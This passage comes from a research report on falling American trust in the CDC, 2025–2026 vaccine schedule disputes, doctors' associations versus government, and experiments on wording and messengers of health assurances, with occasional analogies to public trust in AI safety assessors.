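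The breakdown by type of trust may be more useful to anyone making safety claims. People rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, and their openness lowest, at 3.33. Only 42 percent thought scientists pay attention to others' views. Across countries, trust in scientists was not clearly related to trust in the national government, so a public that trusts scientists may still doubt an agency that employs them.

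### How the CDC lost both parties

KFF (2026), a nonprofit that researches health policy, found in January 2026 that 47 percent of Americans trusted the CDC to provide reliable information about vaccines. In 2020, 85 percent had trusted the agency on the coronavirus, including 90 percent of Republicans, according to a KFF news release. The two questions differ, and Hamel and Kearney (2026), who run KFF's polling, note in *Vaccine Attitudes and Trust* that the wording of KFF's questions has changed over time. The exact size of the fall is therefore uncertain, but a change of wording is unlikely to explain most of it.

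Trust in the CDC fell first among Republicans. By September 2023 only 40 percent of them trusted it on vaccines, compared with 88 percent of Democrats. Trump then returned to office and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a former anti-vaccine activist, his health secretary. By spring 2025 trust had fallen to 70 percent among Democrats and risen to 51 percent among Republicans, as the Virginia news site WYDaily (2025) reported from KFF's polling. In September 2025 KFF found that it had fallen to 39 percent among Republicans and 64 percent among Democrats, according to Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years*.

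By contrast, in a second survey series, trust in the CDC's recommendations for improving health in general stayed between 74 and 78 percent from 2022 to 2025, then fell from 77 to 50 percent in a single year. The latest report in the series, *One Year In* (2026), which the de Beaumont Foundation produced with Harvard's public health school, is based on interviews with 2,205 adults in March and April 2026.

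| Poll | Date | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | September 2023 | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| KFF | Spring 2025 | 59% | 70% | 51% |
| KFF | September 2025 | 50% | 64% | 39% |
| KFF | January 2026 | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont | March 2025 | 77% | 92% | 63% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont | March–April 2026 | 50% | 34% | 67% |

In the Harvard series, Democrats trusted the CDC more than Republicans did by 29 points in 2025, and less by 33 points a year later. People evidently judged the agency by who ran it, but they also seem to have judged its work. *A View from 100 Days* (2025), which reports a survey the same partners carried out two months into Trump's term, found that 76 percent of Democrats expected the new leaders to lower their trust in federal health agencies, yet 92 percent still trusted the CDC's recommendations. Democrats' trust then fell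 over a year in which the new leaders cut programmes and reduced the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. By spring 2026, 68 percent of Americans, including 54 percent of Republicans, thought that leaders' personal beliefs influenced the agencies' recommendations too much.

Changing the CDC's leadership won over few of the people who had distrusted the agency. In the 2026 poll, 80 percent of Republicans approved of what federal health agencies had been doing, but the share who trusted the CDC was only four points higher than a year earlier. The share of Democrats who trusted it fell by 58 points. This is a discouraging precedent for a government AI tester that answers to the president.

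Some of the damage may have spread to agencies that Trump does not control. Between the two Harvard polls, trust in state health departments fell from 90 to 70 percent among Democrats and from 72 to 63 percent among Republicans. About nine in ten people in both parties still trusted doctors, and medical associations also did better than the CDC.

### Why the two polls disagree about Democrats

The two polls found similar shares of Americans who trust the CDC, 47 and 50 percent, but they differ on how that trust splits by party. In KFF's poll, 55 percent of Democrats, 46 percent of independents and 43 percent of Republicans trust the agency. That is close to low trust across all three groups, whereas the Harvard poll shows trust divided by party. The right remedy depends partly on which poll is more accurate.

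Chance cannot explain the 21-point difference among Democrats, since KFF's margin of error for them is 6 points. The polls cover different subjects, which probably explains much of the difference among Republicans. Many of them doubt the agency on vaccines but like the rest of Kennedy's programme, and 83 percent supported the new dietary guidelines. Democrats object to Kennedy most strongly on vaccines, so the vaccine question should have produced the lower figure among them, but it produced the higher one. The difference in wording between KFF's "information" and Harvard's "recommendations" also seems to matter little. When KFF asked Democrats about the agencies' recommendations on childhood vaccines, 51 percent had at least some confidence in them.

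The pollsters' different party definitions probably explain little of the difference between their results. Harvard counts people who lean towards the Democrats as Democrats, while KFF appears to count many of them as independents. But 46 percent of KFF's independents trusted the CDC, so counting the leaners as Democrats would lower KFF's Democratic figure by only a few points unless they were exceptionally distrustful. Timing also seems unlikely to explain the difference. Harvard conducted its interviews two months later, but KFF's polling dashboard for July 2026 still showed similar shares of Democrats and Republicans trusting the agency.

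Jamieson's explanation is the order of the questions. The Harvard pollsters first asked people how much they had trusted health agencies before Trump took office, then whether the agencies' new leaders under Trump had changed their trust, and then how much they trusted the CDC now. Jamieson told Grabenstein (2026), in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*, that this order makes "polarized partisan answers" more likely. Someone who has just said that Trump's appointees lowered their trust may feel obliged to rate the CDC poorly. The 2025 survey apparently asked about trust before asking about new leaders, so the fall between the two years may combine a real change with an effect of question order.

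Order is the most plausible of these explanations, though only an experiment that varied it at random could show how much it matters. Democrats have still lost a great deal of trust in the CDC. KFF, using a different questionnaire, found that their trust had dropped 33 points since 2023. But only one poll supports the claim that they now trust the agency much less than Republicans do.

### Distrusting the agency, accepting the vaccine

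Acceptance of vaccines has fallen much less than trust in the agency that recommends them. In January 2026, KFF found that 82 percent of adults were confident that the polio vaccine is safe for children and 81 percent said the same of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, including at least eight in ten in each party. In the Harvard poll, 77 percent wanted schools to require routine vaccinations. People have reasons to accept these vaccines besides trust in the agency, such as their doctor's advice and decades of use.

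Newer products have less of this protection. KFF found that 79 percent of Democrats but only 28 percent of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines are safe for children. A newly released AI model is more like the COVID-19 vaccine than the polio vaccine, because few users know anyone with long experience of it and they have no equivalent of a family doctor to ask about it. The comparison is loose, because politicians had also fought over the COVID-19 vaccine from the beginning.

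### What surveys can reveal about causes

Researchers have blamed the American declines on mandates, changes in official advice, overstated certainty, cues from political leaders and the change of leadership at the health agencies. Repeated surveys can show when trust fell and among whom, which can weaken some of these explanations. They are much less useful when several possible causes occurred at the same time.

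The change of leadership is the best-supported explanation for the fall in trust in the CDC. Trust was stable for three years, fell after the new leaders arrived, and fell most among people who opposed them. But those leaders also changed the agency's recommendations and cut its programmes, so the surveys cannot separate dislike of Kennedy from dislike of his decisions. Asking people why they changed their minds only partly solves this problem. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 52 percent of Republicans said that the new leadership had made them trust federal health agencies more, although the share who trusted the CDC had risen by only four points. Some of them may have moved from strong distrust to mild distrust, and others may have been expressing approval of Trump.

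Cues from politicians probably explain some of the earlier split over scientists. A study described in Undark's *The Uncertain Resiliency of Public Trust in Science* (2025) reported that 12 percent of adults became more sceptical of scientific expertise and 20 percent became more trusting, and attributed both changes to Trump's dismissal of science during his first term. An attack on experts may therefore raise trust in them among the attacker's opponents, as Hyde's account would predict. It is hard to say how much cues contributed to the Republican decline because most of it came between November 2020 and December 2021, a period that included the vaccine rollout, the first vaccine mandates and the arrival of a Democratic president.

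One weakness of explaining lost trust by mandates, changed advice and overstated certainty is that Democrats lived through them too and kept most of their confidence in scientists. They could still have reduced trust among people who were already wary of regulation. Jamieson argues that many people object to the policies that follow from science more than to the science, and that scientists lost some trust by failing to warn that their conclusions might change. Both claims are plausible, but an annual national poll can hardly test them. Comparing places with and without mandates would test the first claim better, as would experiments on the wording of official advice for the second.

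No single explanation covers the whole record. Milkoreit and Smith point out that theories about conservative hostility to government do not explain the rise in liberal trust. Mills and St. Clair (2025), in *The Strange New Politics of Science*, think the usual explanations based on ignorance, ideology and special interests are each incomplete. Science is also one of several institutions that the parties now trust to different degrees. According to *Public opinion trends in American society*, Democrats have more confidence than Republicans in education, medicine and the press, while Republicans have more in the military, organised religion and the Supreme Court. In the 1970s the parties clearly differed only over big companies and trade unions.

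The next Democratic presidency will be a better test of how much leadership affects trust in the CDC. If Democrats' trust recovers and Republicans' trust falls before the agency changes its advice, people are mainly judging who is in charge. If trust changes only after the advice does, the agency's work matters more than these surveys have proved.

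## What happened when medical bodies contradicted the government

For decades the main US doctors' associations gave the same vaccine advice as the CDC, so Americans who distrusted the CDC did not have to choose whose advice to follow. In 2025 the government changed its advice, while the associations mostly kept theirs. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), which represents children's doctors, and the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' association, openly contradicted the CDC. More people said they would follow the associations than the government, even among Republicans, but about half would not commit to either.

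### From one schedule to several

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to CDC Vaccine Recommendations in 2025 and 2026* (2026), a committee of outside experts called the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices reviewed the evidence and voted on vaccine recommendations for over sixty years. The CDC's director then decided whether to adopt them. Kennedy removed all 17 members in June 2025 and appointed replacements, some of whom held anti-vaccine views. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn and to leave the decision to parents and their doctor if the mother had tested negative for the virus.

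In November 2025 the CDC also rewrote its web page on autism. It had previously stated there that studies showed no link between vaccines and autism. It now stated that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility. The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. The AMA replied that decades of studies had found no link, and the AAP's president asked the CDC to take the new text down.

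On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the routine childhood vaccine schedule from 17 diseases to 11 without consulting even the new committee. The AAP kept its own schedule, which still called for a first hepatitis B dose within 24 hours of birth. Some states had already stopped relying on the CDC. Healthbeat's *Kennedy’s take on vaccine science fractures cohesive national public health strategies* (2025) described the end of a common national policy that had lasted three decades. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii, all with Democratic governors, formed the West Coast Health Alliance to give joint advice, and several northeastern states set up a similar group.

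The AAP and other medical groups sued the government, and on 16 March a federal judge suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and every vote the committee had taken since Kennedy remade it. The judge objected to the new schedule on procedural grounds, finding that the CDC could not lawfully change the schedule without the committee. But the suspended votes included one that recommended a new product to protect infants against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common lung infection, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether that recommendation still stands.

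Trump responded on 10 August with an executive order, the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026). It recommends vaccines against 11 diseases for all children, favours splitting the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three separate shots, and advises states to reconsider their vaccine requirements for schoolchildren. Legal scholars told Mosbergen (2026), in *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines*, that an executive order cannot change the federal schedule, which then still listed routine vaccines for 16 diseases. Gray (2026) reported in *Trump's vaccine executive order draws bipartisan criticism, pushback from doctors* that some Republican lawmakers also criticised the order.

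By autumn the official process had stalled. At an appeal hearing in October, the government's lawyer said that the committee could not meet because a court might block any new members as well (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that the appeal judges had doubts about the ruling and that it was unclear what authority the ruling rested on. A parent looking for advice that month could find a federal schedule that a court had restored, a shorter list from the president, the AAP's schedule and, in some states, separate state advice.

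### Whom people said they would follow

Days after the CDC changed its autism page, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,006 adults whose recommendation they would accept if the AMA and the CDC disagreed about the safety of a vaccine. In February 2026, it asked another 1,650 adults the same question, with almost identical results, and added a question about a disagreement between the AAP and the CDC over hepatitis B vaccine for newborns (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The table's "not sure" figures for each party were calculated by subtracting the other three answers from 100%.

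| Disagreement | Who answered | Would accept the doctors' association | Would accept the CDC | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA and CDC on a vaccine's safety, November 2025 | All adults | 35% | 16% | 21% | 27% |
| | Democrats | 43% | 18% | 8% | 31% |
| | Independents | 31% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| | Republicans | 31% | 13% | 32% | 24% |
| AAP and CDC on hepatitis B vaccine for newborns, February 2026 | All adults | 42% | 11% | 16% | 32% |

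Surprisingly, Republicans preferred the AMA to the CDC by more than two to one even though a Republican president controlled the CDC, which suggests that people do not judge an agency only by who runs it. Agreement with the AMA about autism does not explain the preference either. When asked which version of the CDC's page was closer to their own opinion, 48 percent of Republicans chose the new wording and 33 percent the old. The question about the AMA did not identify the vaccine or which body thought it unsafe, so many people probably answered from a general impression of doctors and government.

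Apparent support for both associations fell by roughly half when the question involved a conflict. In February, 77 percent of adults were confident that the AAP gives trustworthy health information, but only 42 percent would side with it in a dispute about hepatitis B. For the AMA, the figures were 73 and 34 percent. Some of this drop is caution, since "not sure" is a reasonable reply to a hypothetical dispute with no details. Still, asking about one institution at a time will overstate how many people would side with it in a dispute.

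Many people also had not noticed the dispute. In November, half of adults did not know what the CDC's page said about autism, 20 percent correctly picked the new wording, and 19 percent thought the old wording was still there. Two months later, KFF found that about half of adults had heard little or nothing about the cut to the childhood vaccine schedule, even though it affected nearly every family with young children. Disputes over an AI model's risk rating will presumably reach even fewer people.

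People aged 65 and over preferred the AMA to the CDC by 50 percent to 13, while adults under 30 were split, with 24 percent preferring the CDC and 19 percent the AMA. Yet adults under 30 were the age group most likely to say that vaccines have no link to autism, at 68 percent. Evidently people can agree with the AMA without seeing it as an authority.

The preference for professional bodies extends beyond vaccines. If the National Academy of Sciences and the Environmental Protection Agency disagreed about the causes of climate change, 30 percent would accept the academy's conclusion and 14 percent the agency's. Again, more than half chose neither or were unsure.

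### Career scientists and their political leaders

Americans trust career scientists at the federal health agencies more than they trust the agencies' leaders. In the February survey, 67 percent were confident that the scientists give the public trustworthy information, and 43 percent were confident in the leaders. Confidence in the CDC as a whole was 60 percent, and confidence in Kennedy was 38 percent.

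The finding suggests that the CDC could recover some trust if people could hear its scientists separately from its leaders, which they seldom can now. Everything on the agency's website appears under the same name, so a reader of the autism page can't tell whether a career scientist agreed with it. The advisory committee used to solve part of this problem because its members voted in public before the director decided, so anyone could see when the director overruled them.

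Some of the 24-point gap may come from asking about scientists most people can't name. Anthony Fauci, a career government scientist and the best-known face of the pandemic response, scored 54 percent when Annenberg asked people how confident they had been in him while he was in office, well below the figure for career scientists in general. A scientist who regularly contradicted the agency's leaders on television might soon become as controversial as they are.

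Concern about political interference is at least as common among Republicans as among Democrats. KFF found that 40 percent of Republicans and 44 percent of Democrats had at least some confidence that the health agencies base decisions on science rather than officials' personal views. Kennedy had predicted that the shorter childhood vaccine schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". Of the people who had heard about the change, 53 percent said it made them trust the agencies less and 14 percent said more. Even supporters of Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again movement were almost equally split, with 28 percent trusting the agencies more and 27 percent less.

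### What parents believed and did

Confidence in older childhood vaccines had survived the loss of trust in the CDC and was still high in both parties in October 2026, according to KFF. The hepatitis B results are more telling because the CDC had just dropped that vaccine from the routine list when KFF ran its January poll. In that poll, 70 percent of adults were confident that the vaccine is safe for children, including 85 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans.

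Support for compulsory vaccination also held up. In the 2026 Harvard poll, 91 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans wanted schools to require routine vaccines, and overall support has barely changed since 2021. In a 2025 KFF survey, 81 percent of parents supported existing school vaccine requirements.

Vaccination has declined slowly, and much less than trust in the CDC over the same years. In the 2019–20 school year, 95 percent of children had received the MMR, polio and diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines, according to The Hill's *1 in 6 parents reject vaccine recommendations*. By 2024–25, CDC figures show that about 92 percent of children starting school had received them and 3.6 percent had an exemption from at least one required vaccine.

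School requirements explain much of this difference, and trust in doctors explains some of the rest. KFF found that even among parents who support Trump's or Kennedy's movement, more trust their child's paediatrician on vaccines than trust Kennedy. High vaccination rates are therefore weak evidence that people trust the institution behind the recommendation, and a government would be wrong to conclude from a 92 percent childhood vaccination rate that its credibility was intact.

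A fall of about three points also matters. Public health experts usually recommend that 95 percent of children be immunized, because measles spreads easily below that level. For diseases like this, a small minority who stop accepting the evidence can matter more than a large majority who only complain about the CDC. The parents who refuse are also unevenly distributed. In the same survey of parents, one in six had skipped or delayed a vaccine other than those for flu or COVID-19. The Spokesman-Review reported that the share was 8 percent among Democrats and 36 percent among white parents who called themselves very religious. The AAP's president said in August 2026 that measles cases were at a 35-year high.

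The dispute between the CDC and the doctors cannot have caused the decline in vaccination rates up to 2024–25, because it had barely begun. Annenberg found that the share of adults who rejected the claim that vaccines explain rising autism had also fallen before the dispute, from 71 percent in April 2021 to 65 percent in October 2023. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes vaccination rates as still falling and exemptions as still rising, but it will take years to learn how much the dispute contributed, because a baby born in January 2026 will not appear in school-entry figures until about 2031.

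### Arguments for and against a rival authority

The events of 2025 and 2026 give some support to the idea that a second trusted body can keep people relying on evidence when the first loses credibility. When the CDC changed its advice, the AAP still published a complete schedule, which doctors could follow instead of obeying the CDC or improvising. The AAP also had the standing and money to sue, and its lawsuit restored most of the federal schedule. Among adults who chose a side on hepatitis B, about four in five chose the AAP.

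The AAP could do this because of work it had done long before the dispute. Doctors knew it, parents knew their doctors, and its advice had matched the CDC's for years. Both bodies relied on the same research, much of it federally funded, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked and their disagreement was more informative. An organisation founded in 2025 to oppose Kennedy would probably have had far less influence. The same would probably be true of rival assessors of AI created only after a regulator had failed.

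Others see the same events as a breakdown. Drew Altman, KFF's president, said in the announcement of its January poll that the country no longer had "a trusted national voice on vaccines". When several bodies give different advice, people can pick whichever suits them. The state alliances make this worse in one respect, because Democratic governors lead most of the states involved and a Republican parent may hear their advice as the Democratic Party's position. Nearly a third of Republicans would accept neither the AMA nor the CDC, so a rival body can do little to persuade them.

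The evidence for this pessimistic view is weaker than it looks. Before 2025 pollsters had little reason to ask whom people would follow if the AMA and the CDC disagreed, so nobody knows how many would already have answered "neither". Answering "not sure" also doesn't mean ignoring all advice. In Annenberg's February survey, 86 percent of adults were confident in their own doctor or nurse, and a parent who cannot choose between two national bodies will usually ask that doctor or nurse. Many paediatricians follow the AAP, so the parent may end up following its advice without having chosen to.

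The AAP and AMA seem to have helped more than they harmed, at least for vaccines that people already accepted. The CDC would have changed its autism page whether or not anyone objected, and if the doctors had said nothing, worried parents would have had only the new version. But the associations had an easier task than an assessor who must vouch for something new. They also seem to have won over few of the people who had already rejected the medical consensus. In KFF's survey of parents, only 9 percent believed the MMR vaccine can cause autism, while 48 percent did not know enough to say. A trusted second opinion could still reach those undecided parents, who are also the most likely to give up on experts altogether if the argument goes on for another decade.

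## Experiments on how health assurances are worded and who gives them

The CDC's leaders and politics had also changed by the time it rewrote its autism page, so polls cannot separate the effect of the wording from the effects of those changes. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign people to read different messages. Since 2020, most experiments on health assurances have concerned COVID-19 vaccines. They suggest that admitting uncertainty does little harm, that doctors and scientists are safer messengers than politicians, and that a scientific body can lose a lot of trust by backing a candidate. Most of the effects are small. Researchers often state them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and by convention call a difference of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

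### Disclosure and reassurance

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) compared specific and vague descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine among more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Some participants read specific facts, good or bad, for example that the vaccine was less safe or less effective than a flu vaccine. Others read only that its side effects were "acceptable" or that it was "sufficiently effective". The specific bad news made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. The vague descriptions did not make people more willing to take it, and left them with less trust and more belief in conspiracy theories.

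An authority with bad news gains little acceptance by being vague, which makes the trade-off people often describe, between acceptance now and trust later, less difficult. Petersen thinks trust matters more in any case. In Medical Xpress' *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* (2021), he calls it the most crucial factor in public support for vaccines, and one that authorities will need again for booster doses and the next health crisis. That is plausible, but the experiment measured people's immediate response to a message, so any effect on later trust is an inference.

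Two British experiments tested how people react when an assurance turns out to be too optimistic. In one, run in November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people to imagine a government representative announcing a new vaccine. One group heard that it was 60 percent effective. The other heard that it was between 50 and 70 percent effective, and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Everyone then read that the most reliable research put the figure closer to 40 percent. Before this news, the two groups had almost identical trust in the representative and willingness to take the vaccine. Afterward both measures fell in both groups, but by 0.34 standard deviations more among people who had heard the single figure.

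The caveat helped even though the true figure fell outside the stated range. The participants were not especially trusting, and rated the government's handling of the pandemic 2.13 out of 5 on average. But the cautious announcement also contained other hedges, such as that the vaccine would "hopefully" bring infections down, so the range may not explain the whole effect.

Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, tested the effect of giving a range with an estimate. In December 2020 they gave 2,165 British adults the same estimate of a vaccine's effectiveness or safety, either alone, with a range, or with a range and an explanation of it. Adding a range did not make people less willing to take the vaccine. The researchers then told participants that the estimate had moved to the bad end of the range. When the estimate was about effectiveness, people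 who had seen a range were significantly more willing to take the vaccine after this update than people who had seen only the single figure.

The benefit was smaller for safety and not statistically significant, perhaps because the update only raised the risk of serious side effects from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, which did not trouble many people. Explaining the safety range also lowered people's rating of the vaccine's safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. The case for stating uncertainty is therefore weakest for safety claims, which are the kind AI developers make.

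Candour may also reduce trust more with AI than with vaccines. Reviewing earlier research, Stedtnitz and colleagues note that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts, and worse to uncertainty expressed in words than in numbers. Vaccine trials produce numerical ranges that most specialists accept, whereas a rating of "low rather than very low" is a verbal judgement on a question that divides specialists.

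### How sceptics respond to balance

A message can also be open about a product's benefits and risks without reporting any particular bad news. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) rewrote official British texts to give both sides, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct common misunderstandings. One original, from the National Health Service website, simply described COVID-19 vaccines as "safe and effective". The rewritten version gave the results of a typical trial and the frequency of common side effects.

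Unvaccinated adults under 50 rated the two vaccine texts almost equally trustworthy on average, at 5.39 out of 7 for the balanced text and 5.28 for the original. But people who doubted the vaccines found the balanced text more trustworthy, and it made them less angry and less inclined to argue back. Only the roughly 14 percent who were most enthusiastic about the vaccines trusted the original more, and they trusted both texts a great deal. Willingness to be vaccinated was about the same whichever text people read.

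A companion experiment asked 1,034 British adults about a new nuclear power plant. Sceptics again trusted the balanced text more, and this time so did participants overall, by 0.17 standard deviations for the information and 0.20 for its producer. But people who read the government's persuasive text were more likely to support the plant. Kerr and colleagues did not ask for people's views of the plant beforehand, so the persuasive text could have raised support or the balanced text could have lowered it.

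The nuclear result is probably the better guide to AI, because citizens cannot individually opt out of a power plant and the government wants them to tolerate a decision. A government that needs majority support by next month could reasonably conclude from this experiment that it should leave the drawbacks out. Doing so would reduce trust, however, mostly among people who had little to begin with. The experiment also did not name the source of each text, so it does not show whether a sceptic would give the same credit to a balanced text that carried a distrusted agency's logo.

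Vaccine-hesitant people say they want fuller information. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 of them, in which almost 35 percent said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of that group, about 91 percent complained that the communication was incomprehensible and 61 percent that it left out key information. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments, because people can't reliably tell what changed their own minds.

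### Doubt without evidence

Stated uncertainty can also mislead. Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, led a test of the CDC's old and new autism pages, published in *Science* as *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026). According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the researchers showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text judged vaccines riskier and were less willing to get recommended vaccinations. They also trusted the CDC less and reasoned in more conspiratorial ways. The effects were similar regardless of people's politics.

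This looks like the opposite of Petersen's result, in which an authority gained trust by admitting a weakness. But Petersen's text disclosed a specific fact about a product, while the CDC's new page raised an open-ended possibility and accused health authorities of ignoring studies that supported a link. That accusation was unlikely to make readers trust health authorities more. Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, one of Böhm's co-authors, told the University of Copenhagen (2026) that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt "out of proportion to the evidence".

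Most readers cannot tell an honest caveat from a manufactured one, so whoever controls an agency's website can lower confidence in a safe product about as easily as a careful scientist can lower it in a dangerous one. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly to a page in the CDC's name, even though they disagree about who should run the agency.

### Endorsements by politicians

If people trust those who share their values, Donald Trump should have been the best person to recommend COVID-19 vaccines to Republicans. Some experiments support this. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink, Chu and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican leaders endorse the vaccine scored 5.7 percent higher on intention to be vaccinated than those who saw a neutral message, and 7 percent higher than those who saw Democratic leaders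 endorse it. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele and colleagues, 2021) found that unvaccinated Trump voters who watched a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine were 85 percent more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get it. The experiment had only 387 participants, so the size of that effect is very uncertain.

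An endorsement that encourages a politician's supporters can still make the public as a whole less willing to get vaccinated. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 American respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, among nearly 15,000 respondents, Trump's endorsement lowered the share who expected to get a vaccine by 9 points, because it put off Democrats more than it encouraged Republicans. By April 2021 the researchers were surveying only people who were still unvaccinated, and endorsements by Barack Obama and Joe Biden made both Democrats and Republicans less willing to get vaccinated. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that Democrats still unvaccinated by then may have had weak ties to the party.

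These findings are compatible, since Pink and Robertson questioned only the group that Trump was most likely to persuade. A national broadcast cannot reach only that group, but advertising can come close. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (2023), Larsen, Ryan and colleagues edited Trump's pro-vaccine remarks on Fox News into a 27-second advertisement. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 counties chosen at random from Trump-leaning areas with low vaccination rates. The advertisement reached about 6 million people, and the researchers then counted vaccinations instead of asking people about their intentions.

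The estimated gain was 103 vaccinations per county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. That would be very cheap, but the estimate may well be wrong. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a loss of about 52 vaccinations per county to a gain of about 257. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence of a benefit, and even then the result missed the normal standard for significance (p = 0.097). When they analyzed vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight, it missed a looser standard too. The advertisement also seemed to work better in counties where Trump was less popular, which doesn't fit well with the theory that loyalty to Trump explains the effect. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their results justify running a larger experiment, but not planning a campaign around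 a single politician.

### Doctors, scientists and friends

Endorsements by experts have worked better. In Baxter-King's October 2020 experiment, an endorsement by Anthony Fauci raised the share of people who expected to get a vaccine by 5.5 percentage points. Researchers at four American universities also found experts more persuasive than politicians, and warned that politicians' endorsements could increase resistance, according to Northeastern University's *Scientists and doctors are more effective vaccine influencers than politicians and celebrities*.

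The most useful evidence on doctors comes from the Czech Republic, where Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 90 percent trusted the vaccines. The public's most common guess was 50 percent. The researchers gave the true figure to a random part of a national sample of 2,101 people and followed them for nine months, during which that group's vaccination rate rose and stayed higher. The message may have worked because it reported the views of thousands of ordinary doctors rather than one famous doctor's, and because it corrected a mistake that most people were making. AI assessors could copy the method only if specialists agreed to a similar extent.

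Findings are inconsistent on whether expert messages persuade both Democrats and Republicans. *Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine* compared scientific messages with partisan ones. In October 2020 the scientific version more than doubled the odds that Democrats intended to be vaccinated, but had no significant effect on Republicans or independents. In *Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11*, a safety message of a few sentences nearly tripled Republican parents' average score for intention to vaccinate their children, from 1.10 to 3.13, but made no significant difference to Democrats. An increase that large is hard to believe without a replication.

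The ten experiments by Baxter-King and colleagues deserve more weight because they are much larger. Plain information about contagion or a vaccine's effectiveness sometimes had an effect and sometimes had none, but the results were similar for Republicans and Democrats. This was also true when the researchers presented facts about the Delta variant to 8,710 unvaccinated people as part of a conversation with a friend, a doctor or the CDC. There is otherwise little evidence here on lay messengers, even though public health campaigns often recruit them.

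Matching the expert to the audience's politics has had disappointing results. *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA* (2025), a study of 7,800 Americans, found that none of the brief interventions it tested raised conservatives' trust in scientists, including those that presented conservative scientists or findings that suited conservative values. Endorsements by local authority figures can also fail. *Despite misinformation, low trust, and conflict in Somalia, high demand for vaccines* reports that no endorser made a detectable difference in its first survey, perhaps because nearly everyone already wanted the vaccine, and that endorsements by authorities outside the state had a negative effect.

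### Approval before an election

In September 2020, 62 percent of Americans in a KFF poll worried that pressure from the Trump administration would lead the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a COVID-19 vaccine too early. To test the effect of such suspicion, Bokemper, Huber and colleagues ran two survey experiments, reported in *Timing of COVID-19 vaccine approval and endorsement by public figures* (2021). They varied who endorsed the vaccine and whether it was approved a week before or a week after the presidential election. Approval before the election reduced people's intention to be vaccinated by 14 percent, according to the University of Washington (2021).

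People who had been most confident in vaccines were especially sensitive to the politics. Endorsements by politicians divided them by party, while Fauci's raised confidence in every partisan group, though more among Democrats than Republicans. A regulator that appears to hurry for political reasons can therefore lose the support of the people it was counting on, even if it has done nothing wrong. In both cases, the participants knew the date but nothing about the quality of the FDA's review.

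The form of a vaccine's approval affects people's decisions less than they say it will in surveys. In the survey experiment behind *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, people were more hesitant about a vaccine that had only an emergency authorisation, which the FDA can grant more quickly than full approval. In a KFF survey, three in ten unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. After the FDA fully approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 23 August 2021, the rate of first doses fell, according to ContagionLive's *Did Full FDA Approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech Vaccine Increase COVID-19 Vaccinations*. The University of Utah's *How FDA approval affected vaccine uptake* (2022) summarises research by Elise Vandersteen Bailey and Fernando Wilson, who concluded that the approval had not persuaded the unvaccinated.

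Some decline was likely because the most eager people had already had their first dose, but three in ten is a large group to disappear. Many of them probably had other reasons for their decision and cited the missing approval because it sounded respectable. Surveys in which people say they would accept an AI system if a government certified it have the same problem.

### When a scientific journal backs a candidate

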